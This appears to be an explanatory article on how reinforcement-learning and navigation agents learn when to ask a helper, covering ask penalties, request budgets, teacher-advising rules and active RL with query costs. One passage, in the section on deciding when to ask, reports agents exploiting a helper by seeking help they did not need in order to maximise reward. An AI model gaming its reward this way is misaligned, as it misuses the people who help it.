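# Learned help-requesting in navigation and interactive reinforcement learning before language models

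## What an ask action is and how asking is priced

Learned help-requesting is an artificial agent's ability to work out, during a task, when to ask a helper that knows more than it does. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning built such agents from the 1990s to the early 2020s, mostly in simulation. For example, a robot looking for a towel in a scanned model of a house can request directions, and a learning program can pay a fee to see the score for its last move. Because asking has a cost, the agent has to learn when help is worth it. The agents were small neural networks or plain tables of numbers, each built for one kind of task. Later work, such as *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), studies the same problem in multimodal language models.

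Agents in this literature rarely ask for help by putting a question into words. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022), a survey of agents that follow written instructions through buildings, sorts the field by how much the agent can communicate. At the lowest level, the agent receives one instruction and no further help. At the next, it can send a bare signal for help and receive guidance, and at the highest, it can hold a conversation. Most of the agents that learned when to ask belong to the middle level.

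### The agent and its extra action

An agent is a program that receives observations and picks actions, for instance to steer a simulated robot from room to room. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick them, usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. An episode is one attempt at a task, which ends when the agent stops or runs out of time. During an episode, the environment gives the agent rewards, numbers that score what has happened. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of the total, called the return: R = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected return.

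An ask action is an extra action available to the agent. The simplest version is in *Just Ask* (Chi, Eric and colleagues, 2019), which adds one action, "ask", to the agent's usual choices of moving to a neighbouring location or stopping. When the agent asks, it stays where it is, and a simulated user with full knowledge of the building supplies the next step on the shortest path to the target. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) instead gives the agent a second policy, which runs beside the navigation policy and chooses at every step between requesting help and doing nothing. In *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022), the second policy chooses whether the agent or an expert takes the next step.

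The helper is whoever answers the agent's request. Papers also call it an oracle, advisor, assistant or expert. It is usually a program that has the map and computes shortest paths. It is easily confused with a training teacher, which also has privileged information but only labels correct actions while the agent learns. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the two by whether they are still present at test time, as the helper (their "advisor") is and the teacher is not.

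The helper's answer can take several forms. Chi and colleagues' simulated user names a single action. The advisor in Nguyen and colleagues' task gives a short instruction, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". In *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019), the instruction is in natural language written by people and comes with a picture of the place to aim for. In *Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the agent can ask for a fact, such as "Is the target object in view?", and the feedback marks where the object lies in its camera image. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the answer is a reward value, the score of the action the agent has just chosen. In a takeover, as in Singh and colleagues' system, the expert acts in the agent's place.

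Nguyen and colleagues distinguish takeover, which they call direct intervention, from help the agent has to interpret, which they call indirect. The agent always carries out a takeover perfectly because the helper is doing the acting. With indirect help, the agent may ask at the right moment, receive correct directions and then misread them, so a failed task after a request does not by itself show that the request was badly timed.

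### Three ways of charging for help

If the helper is good and asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to ask all the time. Singi and colleagues note that an agent with an optimal expert on call will learn to call at every step unless calls are penalized. The designer therefore has to put a price on asking, and the three pricing schemes pose different problems.

A request penalty is a fixed amount that the designer subtracts from the reward each time the agent asks. Chi and colleagues try values from 0.1 to 0.5, in a task where the agent gains 2 for ending within 3 metres of the target and loses 2 for ending anywhere else. Singh and colleagues split the penalty. In their object-finding task, the agent loses 1 for its first request in an episode, another 0.01 for each step the expert takes, and 10 for failing the task. This split assumes that the interruption is the main burden on a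 person and that a few more seconds of their time hardly matter.

With a request budget, the agent can ask for help without penalty until the budget runs out, after which it gets no more help. Nguyen and colleagues choose this scheme because succeeding often and making few requests conflict, and a budget leaves the agent with the single goal of succeeding as often as possible within B requests. They set B = τT/k, where T is the number of time steps allowed, k is the number of actions that one instruction covers, and τ is the share of the episode during which the agent may be under instruction. The agent therefore gets fewer requests when each instruction covers more actions.

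In active reinforcement learning, the query cost c is the penalty for observing one reward. Krueger and colleagues define the agent's objective as total reward, including rewards the agent does not observe, minus total query cost. A query therefore doesn't change the reward from the action just taken. It can help only by improving later choices, so the agent should query when the value of the information exceeds c.

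### When a request is worth its price

Take a task in which success is worth 1 and failure 0. On its own the agent succeeds with probability 0.6, and with help with probability 0.9. Acting alone yields 0.6 on average, and asking yields 0.9 minus the penalty, so asking pays as long as the penalty is below 0.3. More generally, a request pays when

penalty < (chance of success with help − chance without) × (reward for success − reward for failure).

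In Chi and colleagues' task, the rewards for success and failure differ by 4, so by this rule each question must raise the chance of success by at least 2.5 percentage points to justify a penalty of 0.1, and by 12.5 points to justify a penalty of 0.5. This is only a rough guide, because the agent also earns small rewards along the way, but it did ask less when the penalty was higher, as the rule predicts. In buildings it had not seen before, the agent trained with the low penalty asked 1.92 questions per task and succeeded 73.2% of the time. The agent trained with the high penalty asked only 0.15 questions per task and succeeded 49.4% of the time, barely more than the 47.1% of an agent with no ask action. Singh and colleagues vary the penalty for failure from 1 to 30 while keeping the penalty for the first request at 1. When the failure penalty is 1, even a rescue that is certain to work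 loses the agent slightly more reward than the failure it prevents, so an agent that maximises reward has no reason to ask.

In the single-task example, the agent asks every time at a penalty of 0.29 and never at 0.31. Selective asking appears only when help improves the chance of success more in some situations than in others. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and help raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.97, while the other half are hard, and help raises it from 0.2 to 0.8. Any penalty between 0.02 and 0.6 then makes it right to ask only on the hard tasks. Below that range the agent always asks, and above it the agent never does. If the agent cannot tell hard tasks from easy ones, however, it can only weigh the penalty against the average gain of 0.31, so it again asks either always or never. An agent that asks constantly may therefore have too low a penalty, or it may be unable to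 recognise which tasks it finds hard.

An agent that asks often may also just be bad at the task. Singh and colleagues replaced their trained navigation agent with one that moved at random and retrained the asking policy with the same rewards. The expert's share of the steps rose from about 12% to 99%.

### Whether to ask, and when to spend

With a penalty, the agent can decide on each request separately, asking whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. With a budget, it must also consider later opportunities to ask, because a request used now is not available later and one left over at the end has no value. Suppose a route has three junctions, where help would raise the chance of finishing by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and that these gains are additive. Under a penalty of 0.08, the agent should ask at the second and third junctions. Under a budget of one, it should save its request for the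 third, which requires foreseeing that help will be more useful there. Under a budget of three, it should ask at every junction, even the first, where help adds only 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues' training teacher applies this last point in one of its rules, which is to request help once the remaining requests equal or outnumber the remaining steps.

In the experiments, success depended heavily on when the agent used its budget of help requests. In unseen buildings, an agent that never asked found its object in 6.4% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for one that used up its budget at the start, 25.1% for one that used the same budget at random moments, and 34.5% for one that had learned when to ask.

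Tuning the penalty cannot always replace a budget, because there may be no penalty that makes the agent ask for help the desired number of times. In a small grid world, Singi and colleagues found no penalty that produced a policy completing the task with two calls for help. They suggest that a high penalty distorts the original rewards enough to interfere with learning the task. The drawback of a budget is that it sets the same cap for every task, whether the task needs no help or a great deal.

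### Three ways of deciding when to ask

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. In Chi and colleagues' version, the agent asks when the probabilities its policy assigns to the two most likely moves differ by less than a set number ε. This works on an existing agent without extra training, and the designer can change ε at any time, whereas changing a penalty usually means retraining. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020) describes a cruder rule, in which an expert plays the turn whenever the learner's estimate of its best action falls below a fixed value. That learner asked constantly at first and began to act alone after about ten episodes, at some loss of efficiency. Such rules measure indecision, not the benefit of help, so an agent may ask when two moves are equally good and fail to ask when it is confident in a wrong one.

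An agent can also learn when to ask from a teacher's examples instead of using a threshold. During training, the teacher, a program that can see the map, marks each step as one where the agent should or should not ask, and the agent learns to reproduce the marks from what it can observe itself. The marks come from hand-written rules, such as asking when the agent has strayed too far from the shortest path. Nguyen and colleagues use rules because finding the optimal times to ask would take a lot of computation, since those times depend on the agent's internal state and on a navigation policy that keeps changing during training. Singh and colleagues object that criteria chosen by people may not be the best ones for the agent.

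Chi and colleagues also use an alternative, reinforcement learning on the task reward. The designer adds the ask action and its penalty to the ordinary learning problem, and the agent learns when to ask by trial and error. Nobody has to define what being lost means, but the learned behaviour is sensitive to the rewards. Chi and colleagues' agent asked at every step until they added a term that penalises it for straying from the route its instructions describe. Nguyen and colleagues had argued for imitation partly because, in their view, reward maximisation can produce exploitative policies. Singi and colleagues did find agents exploiting the helper in their experiments, by seeking help they could have done without.

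### Reading the results

The main measure is the success rate, the share of test tasks the agent completes. In navigation, completing a task usually means stopping within a set distance of the target. Many studies add SPL, success weighted by path length, which multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path's length to the length of the agent's path, with a maximum of 1. SPL can mislead when the agent has help. In Singh and colleagues' study, an agent that moved randomly while the expert did almost everything scored 67.7 on SPL, against 33.2 for the trained agent, although the random agent succeeded less often.

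Researchers normally report these figures separately for seen environments, which are buildings the agent trained in but with new tasks, and unseen environments, which are buildings held out for testing. The gap between the two can be very large, because an agent can memorise a floor plan. Nguyen and colleagues' never-asking agent managed 28.4% in seen buildings and 6.4% in unseen ones. The split also tests whether an agent has learned to recognise when it is lost in general, since it could learn only that it tends to get lost in one particular corridor.

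Papers use several units to report how often an agent asks for help. Chi and colleagues report questions per task and the share of all actions that are questions. Singh and colleagues report expert proportion, which is the share of steps the expert takes. These units can't be converted into one another, because one request may lead to a single expert step or a walk through several rooms.

No asking rate means much without the success rate beside it. Nguyen and Daumé's agent made 2.9 requests per task in seen buildings and 5.8 in unseen ones. That looks like an agent sensibly asking more where it knows less, but its success rate fell from 88.4% to 47.5%, so much of the extra help did not get it to the goal. (Nguyen and Daumé later repeated the evaluation with randomness in the agent's behaviour removed. They recommend the newer figures for comparisons and report that their conclusions hold.)

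Even together, the two numbers don't show whether the timing of the requests mattered, since any help may raise success. The natural check is a comparison with an agent that asks about equally often but at random moments.

| Study and test | Never asks | Asks at random | Learned asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, unseen buildings | 6.4% | 25.1% | 34.5% |
| Nguyen and Daumé, unseen buildings | 8.1% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
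| Singh and colleagues, room rearrangement | 6.9% | 77.5% | 90.4% |

The match is exact in the first row, where both agents have the same budget, and close in the third, where the expert takes 40% of the steps under random asking and 39% under learned asking. Nguyen and Daumé matched the chance of asking at each step, but their random agent made more requests per task, 6.8 against the learned agent's 5.8. Learned timing does better in every row, by 9 to 13 percentage points. Random requests still produce most of the improvement over never asking, from about 66% of it in the first row to about 85% in the third.

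## Early reinforcement learners that asked a teacher for advice

The navigation agents compared above ask for help after training, in the buildings where researchers test them. Earlier reinforcement learners asked during training, to learn faster, and researchers then tested them without help. The papers call the helper a teacher and the learner a student. The teacher is usually another program that has already mastered the task, and its advice is the action it would take itself.

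In Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, the student decides when to ask the teacher for advice. Clouse had earlier published *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992) with Utgoff.

Clouse's rule uses the student's Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the student's estimate of the total reward it will eventually earn if it takes action a in situation s. At each step, the student computes the gap between its highest and lowest estimates:

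gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the available actions.

If the gap is below a threshold, the student asks for advice and takes the action the teacher names. Otherwise it chooses for itself, usually taking the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally a random one to explore. Either way, it observes the reward and updates its Q-values as usual, so it learns from advised actions exactly as it does from its own.

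Suppose the threshold is 30 and the student's Q-values for three moves are 400, 395 and 380. The gap between the highest and lowest values is 20, so the student asks for advice. If the third value is 200 instead, the gap is 200 and the student acts alone, even though its top two values are still only 5 apart. Chi and colleagues' confidence threshold would probably trigger a request in the second case, because it compares only the two most likely moves.

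A new student whose estimates all start at the same number has no gap between them, so it asks for advice in every situation. As it learns, the estimates move apart in situations where the choice of action matters, and it stops asking there. Where all actions lead to similar results, the gap stays small however long the student trains, so it keeps asking for advice it doesn't need.

### When the teacher chooses the moment

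Clouse's rule by itself doesn't limit the number of requests. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the teacher a fixed number of pieces of advice and let it decide when to use them. They wanted methods that could also work with human students, whose patience is limited and whose thoughts a teacher can't read. Their teacher therefore sees only the student's situations and actions.

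They compared four rules:

- Early advising spends the budget on the first situations the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for situations where the choice of action matters most. The teacher measures this with Clouse's gap, computed from its own Q-values.
- Mistake correcting adds a condition to importance advising: the teacher speaks up only if the student is about to make a different move from the one it would make. The student has to announce every move in advance.
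- Predictive advising does without the announcement. The teacher trains a classifier on the student's past moves and uses it to guess the next one.

Clouse's student asks for advice when the gap between its own Q-values is small, whereas Torrey and Taylor's teacher gives advice when the gap between its own Q-values is large. The rules differ because a teacher that has finished learning has reasonably accurate Q-values, so a large gap means that a wrong move would lose a lot of reward.

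The main test was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The teacher could give advice 1,000 times, enough for about half the moves in one well-played game, and the student trained for 1,000 games. One type of student used 16 simple features of the game and eventually averaged about 2,600 points per game. A stronger type used 7 carefully designed features and reached about 3,800, compared with an average of 250 for random play.

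When teacher and student used the same features, early advising greatly helped the weaker student but did not significantly change how fast the stronger one learned. Importance advising helped the stronger student, and mistake correcting helped it more. With the best settings, the teacher spread its advice to the stronger student over 20 games under importance advising and 100 under mistake correcting. The advice budget was the same in each case, so the difference in results came from when the teacher gave the advice.

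Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one. Early advising has no threshold to tune, so this tuning may have exaggerated importance advising's lead over it, which was sometimes small. Tuning is less likely to have exaggerated mistake correcting's lead over importance advising, since both had their thresholds tuned.

The results were weaker in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With a budget of 100, importance advising and mistake correcting still tended to do slightly better than the other rules. The teacher's classifier predicted the student's next move correctly only about half the time, compared with roughly 80% or more in most of the Pac-Man tests, and predictive advising lost most of its value.

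The student must also be able to use the advice. Torrey and Taylor start their students with low Q-values, because a student that begins with high estimates for untried actions will try those before it repeats the action the teacher recommended. The teacher need not be better than the student. In Pac-Man, a teacher limited to the weaker feature set sped up the stronger student's learning under mistake correcting and predictive advising, and the student went on to outscore the teacher. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) studied how to choose a teacher for the same game and found that both the teacher's average score and how much the score varies relative to that average matter.

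### When the student asks and the teacher may decline

A teacher that chooses when to give advice has to watch the student constantly, which is a lot to expect of a person. Amir, Kamar and colleagues therefore split the decision between student and teacher in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016). The student decides when to call for the teacher's attention, and the teacher then decides whether to use some of a limited advice budget. Once the teacher has given advice, it keeps watching until the student no longer needs advice.

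They first compared rules that let only the student or only the teacher decide when the student gets advice. They tested these rules again in Pac-Man and with the stronger, 7-feature student, which had already trained alone for 100 games.

| Rule | Who picks the moment | When advice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Early Advising | Teacher | Always, until the budget is gone |
| Early Correcting | Teacher | The student's intended move differs from the teacher's |
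| Advise Important | Teacher | The teacher's gap is above 200 |
| Correct Important | Teacher | The teacher's gap is above 200 and the intended move differs |
| Ask Important | Student | The student's gap is above 50 |
| Ask Uncertain (Clouse's rule) | Student | The student's gap is below 30 |
| Ask Unfamiliar | Student | The situation is unusually far from any the student has met |

Correct Important, which is the same rule as Torrey and Taylor's mistake correcting, clearly performed best. After 200 games with the teacher, its students averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best rule. Students did better under every rule than without advice, but Amir and colleagues found no significant differences among the other six rules. Students learned about equally well under Ask Important and Ask Uncertain, even though they ask when the gap is large under the first and when it is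 small under the second. Clouse's rule also did no better than giving all the advice at the start. At this stage of training, the student's own estimates were evidently a poor guide to when advice would be useful.

The student's requests were still useful. In the combined system, where a student using Ask Important called a teacher using Correct Important, the student scored about as well as under constant supervision (18.5 points higher on average). It asked for attention in about half of all situations until the budget ran out. When Amir and colleagues replaced these requests with random ones at the same rate, the student learned less and took up more of the teacher's time. Many of the situations Ask Important flagged were unimportant, but it missed few important ones, and the teacher could filter out the false alarms.

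In this arrangement, students that followed Clouse's rule, calling the teacher when the gap between their own action values was small, learned significantly less than students that called at random. The teacher advised only when the choice of action mattered, and these students mostly called when it didn't, so the teacher usually gave no advice.

The teacher had to look at 64,711 situations, a modest reduction of about 11% from the 72,382 it looked at when it supervised constantly. Its workload per game fell by more than 40%, from roughly 800 situations to 460, but it took 140 games to use up its advice instead of 90, which offset most of that reduction. Whether fewer situations per game are worth a longer teaching period depends on the job. Amir and colleagues point out that a person in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway and mainly wants fewer interruptions, while an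 expert brought into a laboratory would rather finish early.

### How asking declines during training

A student that asks because it lacks knowledge should ask less as it learns. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* describes a learner that plays the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, a puzzle with 27 positions that takes seven moves to solve. Reaching the goal earns 100, and other legal moves earn nothing. Whenever the learner's best Q-value is below a threshold, an expert moves for it. The learner begins to play alone after about ten games.

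The discount factor is 0.8, so in a perfect solution the correct Q-value is 100 for the final move, 80 for the move before it, 64 for the one before that, and about 26 for the opening move. The learner discovers these values from the last move backwards. If it also learns from the expert's moves, each pass through the solution extends the values back by one move, so even the opening move has a value after about seven games. With a threshold below 26, the learner then no longer needs to ask for advice anywhere along that route. This is consistent with the ten or so games in the study, although the study describes the decline in asking without measuring it, since it plots moves per game rather than requests.

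According to the study, the learner needed more moves once it played alone because it had gained confidence in imperfect moves that still made progress. The threshold allows this because a move can pass it even when a better one exists. For example, if the learner has found a ten-move solution whose opening move is worth about 13, then with a threshold of 10 it stops asking for advice from that position and may never learn of the seven-move solution.

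In a second arrangement, the expert played every other turn whether or not the learner wanted help. This immediately shortened an untrained learner's games from around 100 moves to around 10, but the learner then needed 3,000 training games to reach optimal play, compared with 1,000 for one that had no help. The expert's perfect moves kept the learner away from many positions, so it was slow to learn what to do in them. How much of the puzzle the learner explores depends on how often the expert steps in and whether the learner can ask for help.

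In Pac-Man, requests fell instead because the teacher's advice budget ran out, which happened in fewer than 40 games under every rule in the table except Correct Important. A drop in requests is therefore evidence of learning only if help is still available.

### Why a threshold on value estimates is fragile

Except for those using Ask Unfamiliar, these students all decide when to ask by applying a hand-written rule to their own Q-values, which are least accurate at the start of training, when advice could help most. In Amir and colleagues' experiments, when the student had trained alone for 100 games before meeting the teacher, the teacher had to attend to about 7,700 fewer situations than under constant supervision. After 300 games alone, the reduction was about 92,000. The better-trained student was better at recognising important situations, but it also had less to gain from advice.

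More training does not help if it teaches the student the wrong thing. Amir and colleagues trained some students in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, which normally let the player eat the ghosts for extra points. These students learned to give little weight to the features that would have led them to the pellets in the full game. When they moved to that game, they improved quickly with advice but never improved without it. Ask Unfamiliar did relatively better here than in the earlier tests, probably because situations close to a power pellet were important and looked new to the student.

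The thresholds are another weakness. Amir and colleagues found theirs by experiment, and the values (200, 50 and 30) are in Pac-Man points. If the designer multiplied every reward in the game by ten, the best moves would stay the same, but every rule that uses one of these values would behave differently. Amir and colleagues also expect importance to be a poor guide in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, as when a robot mapping new territory can turn back. They think uncertainty or unfamiliarity would work better there.

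One response was to measure uncertainty without Q-values. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents advise one another while they are all learning. An agent asked for advice first checks how well one of its neural networks predicts the output of another in the student's situation. It considers answering only if the error is small, which suggests that the situation is familiar. The student follows the majority answer. The check protects the student from advisers unfamiliar with its situation, but someone still has to set the error threshold.

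According to *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021), the value of a request depends on the student's current performance and uncertainty, and on the quality and cost of the teacher's advice. The paper leaves open whether the student should ask, because it can measure its own uncertainty, or the teacher, who understands the task better, should step in. Vandenhof's 2020 thesis, *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, drops the hand-set threshold for asking. It makes asking one of the student's actions, with a fixed cost, and the student asks when the estimated value of the information justifies that cost. In Krueger and colleagues' active reinforcement learning, the learner faces the same trade-off, but the cost is for observing rewards instead of getting advice.

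## Active reinforcement learning: paying to see the reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent takes a penalty to learn how good its own move was. Unlike a student that asks for advice, it isn't told which move to make, so it has to work out for itself what to do differently. Krueger and colleagues first presented this setting at a workshop in 2016. They intended it for tasks such as driving in a busy city, where nobody can easily write down a formula for good performance but a person can score the agent's moves as it makes them. Scoring can be expensive. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is how well a patient does, and measuring it may take a costly test.

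The reward counts whether or not the agent incurs the query cost c to see it, just as a patient recovers or doesn't whether or not anyone runs a test. Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward appears immediately and that the agent can query only its current action, not an earlier or hypothetical one. A human scorer would therefore have to be available the whole time, and a fixed cost per query doesn't account for that.

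### Query first, then stop

The simplest version of the problem is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") whose average payouts the agent doesn't know. The agent pulls one arm per round and knows that there will be n rounds. Krueger and colleagues score it by its expected regret, which is how much it loses compared with pulling the best arm every time without paying to look:

Regretₙ = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c·qₜ) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to n.

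Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and qₜ is 1 if the agent queries to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.7, another arm has an average of 0.5, and the query cost is 2. An agent that pulls the worse arm 10 times and queries 6 times has an expected regret of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 2 = 14, with 12 of that from queries.

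The best strategy is to query every round up to some point and then never again. An agent that skips a query enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round to use it, so a query that wasn't worth c with 100 rounds left can't be worth c with 99 left. Finding the exact stopping point requires planning over every set of beliefs the agent could reach. With K arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0, the number of these sets grows as n^(2K) over n rounds, which is around 10⁴⁸ for six arms and 10,000 rounds.

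Even with the best possible strategy, the worst-case regret grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit, where the agent sees every payout. Regret grows faster in an active bandit because the agent loses more in telling two similar arms apart. If their averages differ by Δ, this takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the total loss is about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. In an active bandit, each observation costs c however similar the arms are, so the total is about c/Δ². If the agent instead settles on one arm without finding out which is better, it may lose Δ in every round, or nΔ in total.

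The hardest gap Δ is the one where the loss from learning which arm is better equals the loss from not learning it. In the ordinary bandit, 1/Δ = nΔ gives Δ = n^(−1/2) and a regret of about n^(1/2). In the active bandit, c/Δ² = nΔ gives Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and a regret of about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). Over a million rounds with c = 1, ignoring constant factors, the regret is about 1,000 in the ordinary bandit and about 10,000 in the active bandit.

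### Why the usual exploration rules fail

Reinforcement learners need a rule for trying actions they are unsure about. An optimistic agent values each uncertain action near the top of the range its evidence allows, then takes the action with the highest value. A Thompson sampling agent draws one possible version of the world at random, with likelier versions drawn more often, and acts as if that version were true. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains why neither rule works when the agent must pay a cost c to see a reward. Both agents act as if they already knew the rewards, so they expect a query to cost c and reveal nothing. They therefore never query and never learn.

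Ordinary Q-learning with random exploration also fails. If an action is worth 0.8 and a query subtracts 0.5, taking the action with a query is worth 0.3, while taking it without one is worth 0.8. Querying lowers the value of every action in this way, so the learner comes to avoid all queries, including those it needs.

A more promising approach is to calculate the value of information, which is the agent's expected reward if it chooses after learning something, minus its expected reward if it chooses now. Suppose arm A is known to give an average reward of 0.6, while arm B is equally likely to average 0.2 or 0.9. If the agent chooses now, it takes A and expects 0.6 per round, since B's expected reward is only 0.55. If it first learned B's true average, it would have a 50% chance of choosing B and averaging 0.9, and a 50% chance of choosing A and averaging 0.6, for an expected reward of 0.75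 per round. The information is therefore worth 0.15 per round, or 15 over 100 rounds.

A single payout is much less informative than that. Suppose both arms pay either 1 or 0, and the agent has seen A pay in 60 of 100 pulls and B in 5 of 10. If B pays on the next pull, its record becomes 6 out of 11, or 0.545, which is still below A's 0.6. If it doesn't pay, it falls further behind. Observing one more pull of A can't change the order either. An agent that values queries one at a time therefore treats the next one as worthless and stops. But three payouts in a row would put B ahead, at 8 out of 13 or 0.615, so the agent has to value a run of queries together.

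### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut that does this. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would need to bring a rival arm level with its current favourite, and compares their cost with what it expects to lose by settling on the favourite now. The estimated number of queries is

m = max{1, 2 × min((T + 1) × Δ)², rounded up},

where T is the number of payouts the agent has seen from a rival arm and Δ is that arm's estimated gap behind the favourite. The minimum picks out the rival that would be easiest to bring level. The agent queries if

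c × m < α × (expected regret from settling on the favourite now),

where α is a constant set by the designer. Otherwise it pulls the favourite for all the remaining rounds without looking again.

With 10 observed pulls of the rival and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives 2 × (11 × 0.1)² = 2.42, which rounds up to 3 queries. At c = 2 these cost 6, so with α = 1 the agent queries only if it expects to lose more than 6 by settling now. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that the rival is better by 0.1, so that settling loses 0.01 per round on average. With 1,000 rounds left the expected loss is 10 and the agent queries, but with 500 left the loss is 5 and it stops. At c = 50 the three queries would cost 150, and the agent would query only with more than 15,000 rounds left.

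The estimate also rises as the agent observes more pulls. If the gap is still 0.1 after 100 observed pulls, the formula gives 205 queries, which cost 410 at c = 2. An agent that clearly favours one arm therefore soon stops querying.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the other algorithms, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. Some of the other algorithms ignored the cost, including one that queried with probability 1/t in round t. In a test with six arms and a query cost of 2, the heuristic had slightly less regret than an agent that stopped querying at a preset round. Its performance also depended much less on the choice of α than the other agent's did on the choice of round. The best round to stop depends on the arms' rewards, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

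### Which states are worth a query

Every round of a bandit offers the same choice, but in a sequential task actions also move the agent between states, and some rewards aren't worth querying at any cost above zero. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning what that position is worth. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment around this point called the long-Y, a corridor that splits in two at the far end. The agent passes through every state in the corridor whatever it does, so it should query only the two states beyond the split. With a query cost of c = 10, a rule that queries each state 25 times would waste 250 on every corridor state.

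The agent can see where its actions lead without making a query. In some tasks it should therefore learn the layout before it queries any rewards, so that it can use its queries on the states where it has a choice.

To decide how often to query each state, Krueger and colleagues compare two imagined agents, one that knows the reward there and one that has only the current agent's beliefs. The value of information (VOI) is the difference in the return they can expect from an episode. The number of queries for action a in state s is then

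N(s, a) = k × E × VOI(s, a) / c,

where E is the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to query. With k = 1, 4,096 episodes left and a VOI of 0.01 per episode, the agent makes about 41 queries at c = 1 and about 4 at c = 10. In the corridor of the long-Y the VOI is 0, and so is the number of queries. The formula uses the value of knowing a reward exactly, although a query reveals only one sample of it.

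Their alternative is to query every state the same number of times, N, and choose N by simulation. The agent generates many possible environments, simulates acting in them with different values of N, and keeps the value that does best. One version repeats this at the start of every episode, so that N suits the time remaining.

Krueger and colleagues ran both methods for 4,096 episodes with c = 1 and c = 10. The value-of-information method did better in the long-Y, as they expected. The simulation method did better in a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, and results in a small grid were similar. In the chain, the value-of-information agents collected more reward but lost more than that gain to extra queries. They also made too few of their queries early on, when the answers would have been useful for longest. A smaller k might have reduced the excess queries.

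An agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain at c = 10. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the task's difficulty and the agent's optimistic starting beliefs about rewards. They call the experiments limited and caution against reading them as a rigorous test of the algorithms.

### Planning queries with tree search

Schulze and Evans use two small environments to show that where an agent should query depends on where it has a choice. In Late Fork, the agent walks along a single path and chooses between two actions only at the end, so it should query only there. In Early Fork, it chooses between two paths at the start and then has to follow that path to the end. Every reward on either path affects which one is better, so it should query everywhere.

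Their method treats the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. A query changes those beliefs, so a planner can weigh c against the better choices the new beliefs allow. Exact planning again takes too much computation, so the agent relies on simulation. Before each real move, it draws a possible world from its current beliefs and simulates acting in it, with and without queries. It repeats this many times, stores the average results in a tree of possible futures, and takes the move with the best average. When a simulation runs beyond the tree built so far, a simple Q-learner chooses the remaining actions.

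Schulze and Evans first tried BAMCP, an existing algorithm of this kind that becomes optimal as the number of simulations grows without limit. In practice, it rarely queried. Its Q-learner could learn only from rewards the agent had queried in the real environment. Without that training, it acted poorly in the simulations and made no use of what simulated queries revealed. Queries therefore looked worthless, so the agent didn't make any and the Q-learner stayed untrained.

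Their version, BAMCP++, lets the Q-learner keep learning during each simulation, so that a simulated query leads to better simulated choices. It also averages several playouts before the search starts to favor some actions, because a single unlucky playout could otherwise make a query look bad.

BAMCP scored close to random play on a bandit whose two arms gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of c = 0.5. In games of more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the score of an agent that already knew the better arm but made three unnecessary queries. It did worse in shorter games. Three queries cost 1.5, and choosing the better arm instead of a random one gains 0.3 per round, so the agent needs at least five rounds to recover the cost, even if the queries show which arm is better. A perfect planner would still query in a 12-round game, but only because it would make almost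 no mistakes afterwards, whereas most simulated futures contain mistakes. Even after 100,000 simulations in a 15-round game, BAMCP++ wrongly estimated that it was better not to query on the first move.

For larger tasks, Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners. One used a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic, and the other, First-N, queried the first N times it took each action in each state. The table gives average total returns with c = 0.5. In the fork tasks shown, an agent can earn at most 1 per five-step episode.

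| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

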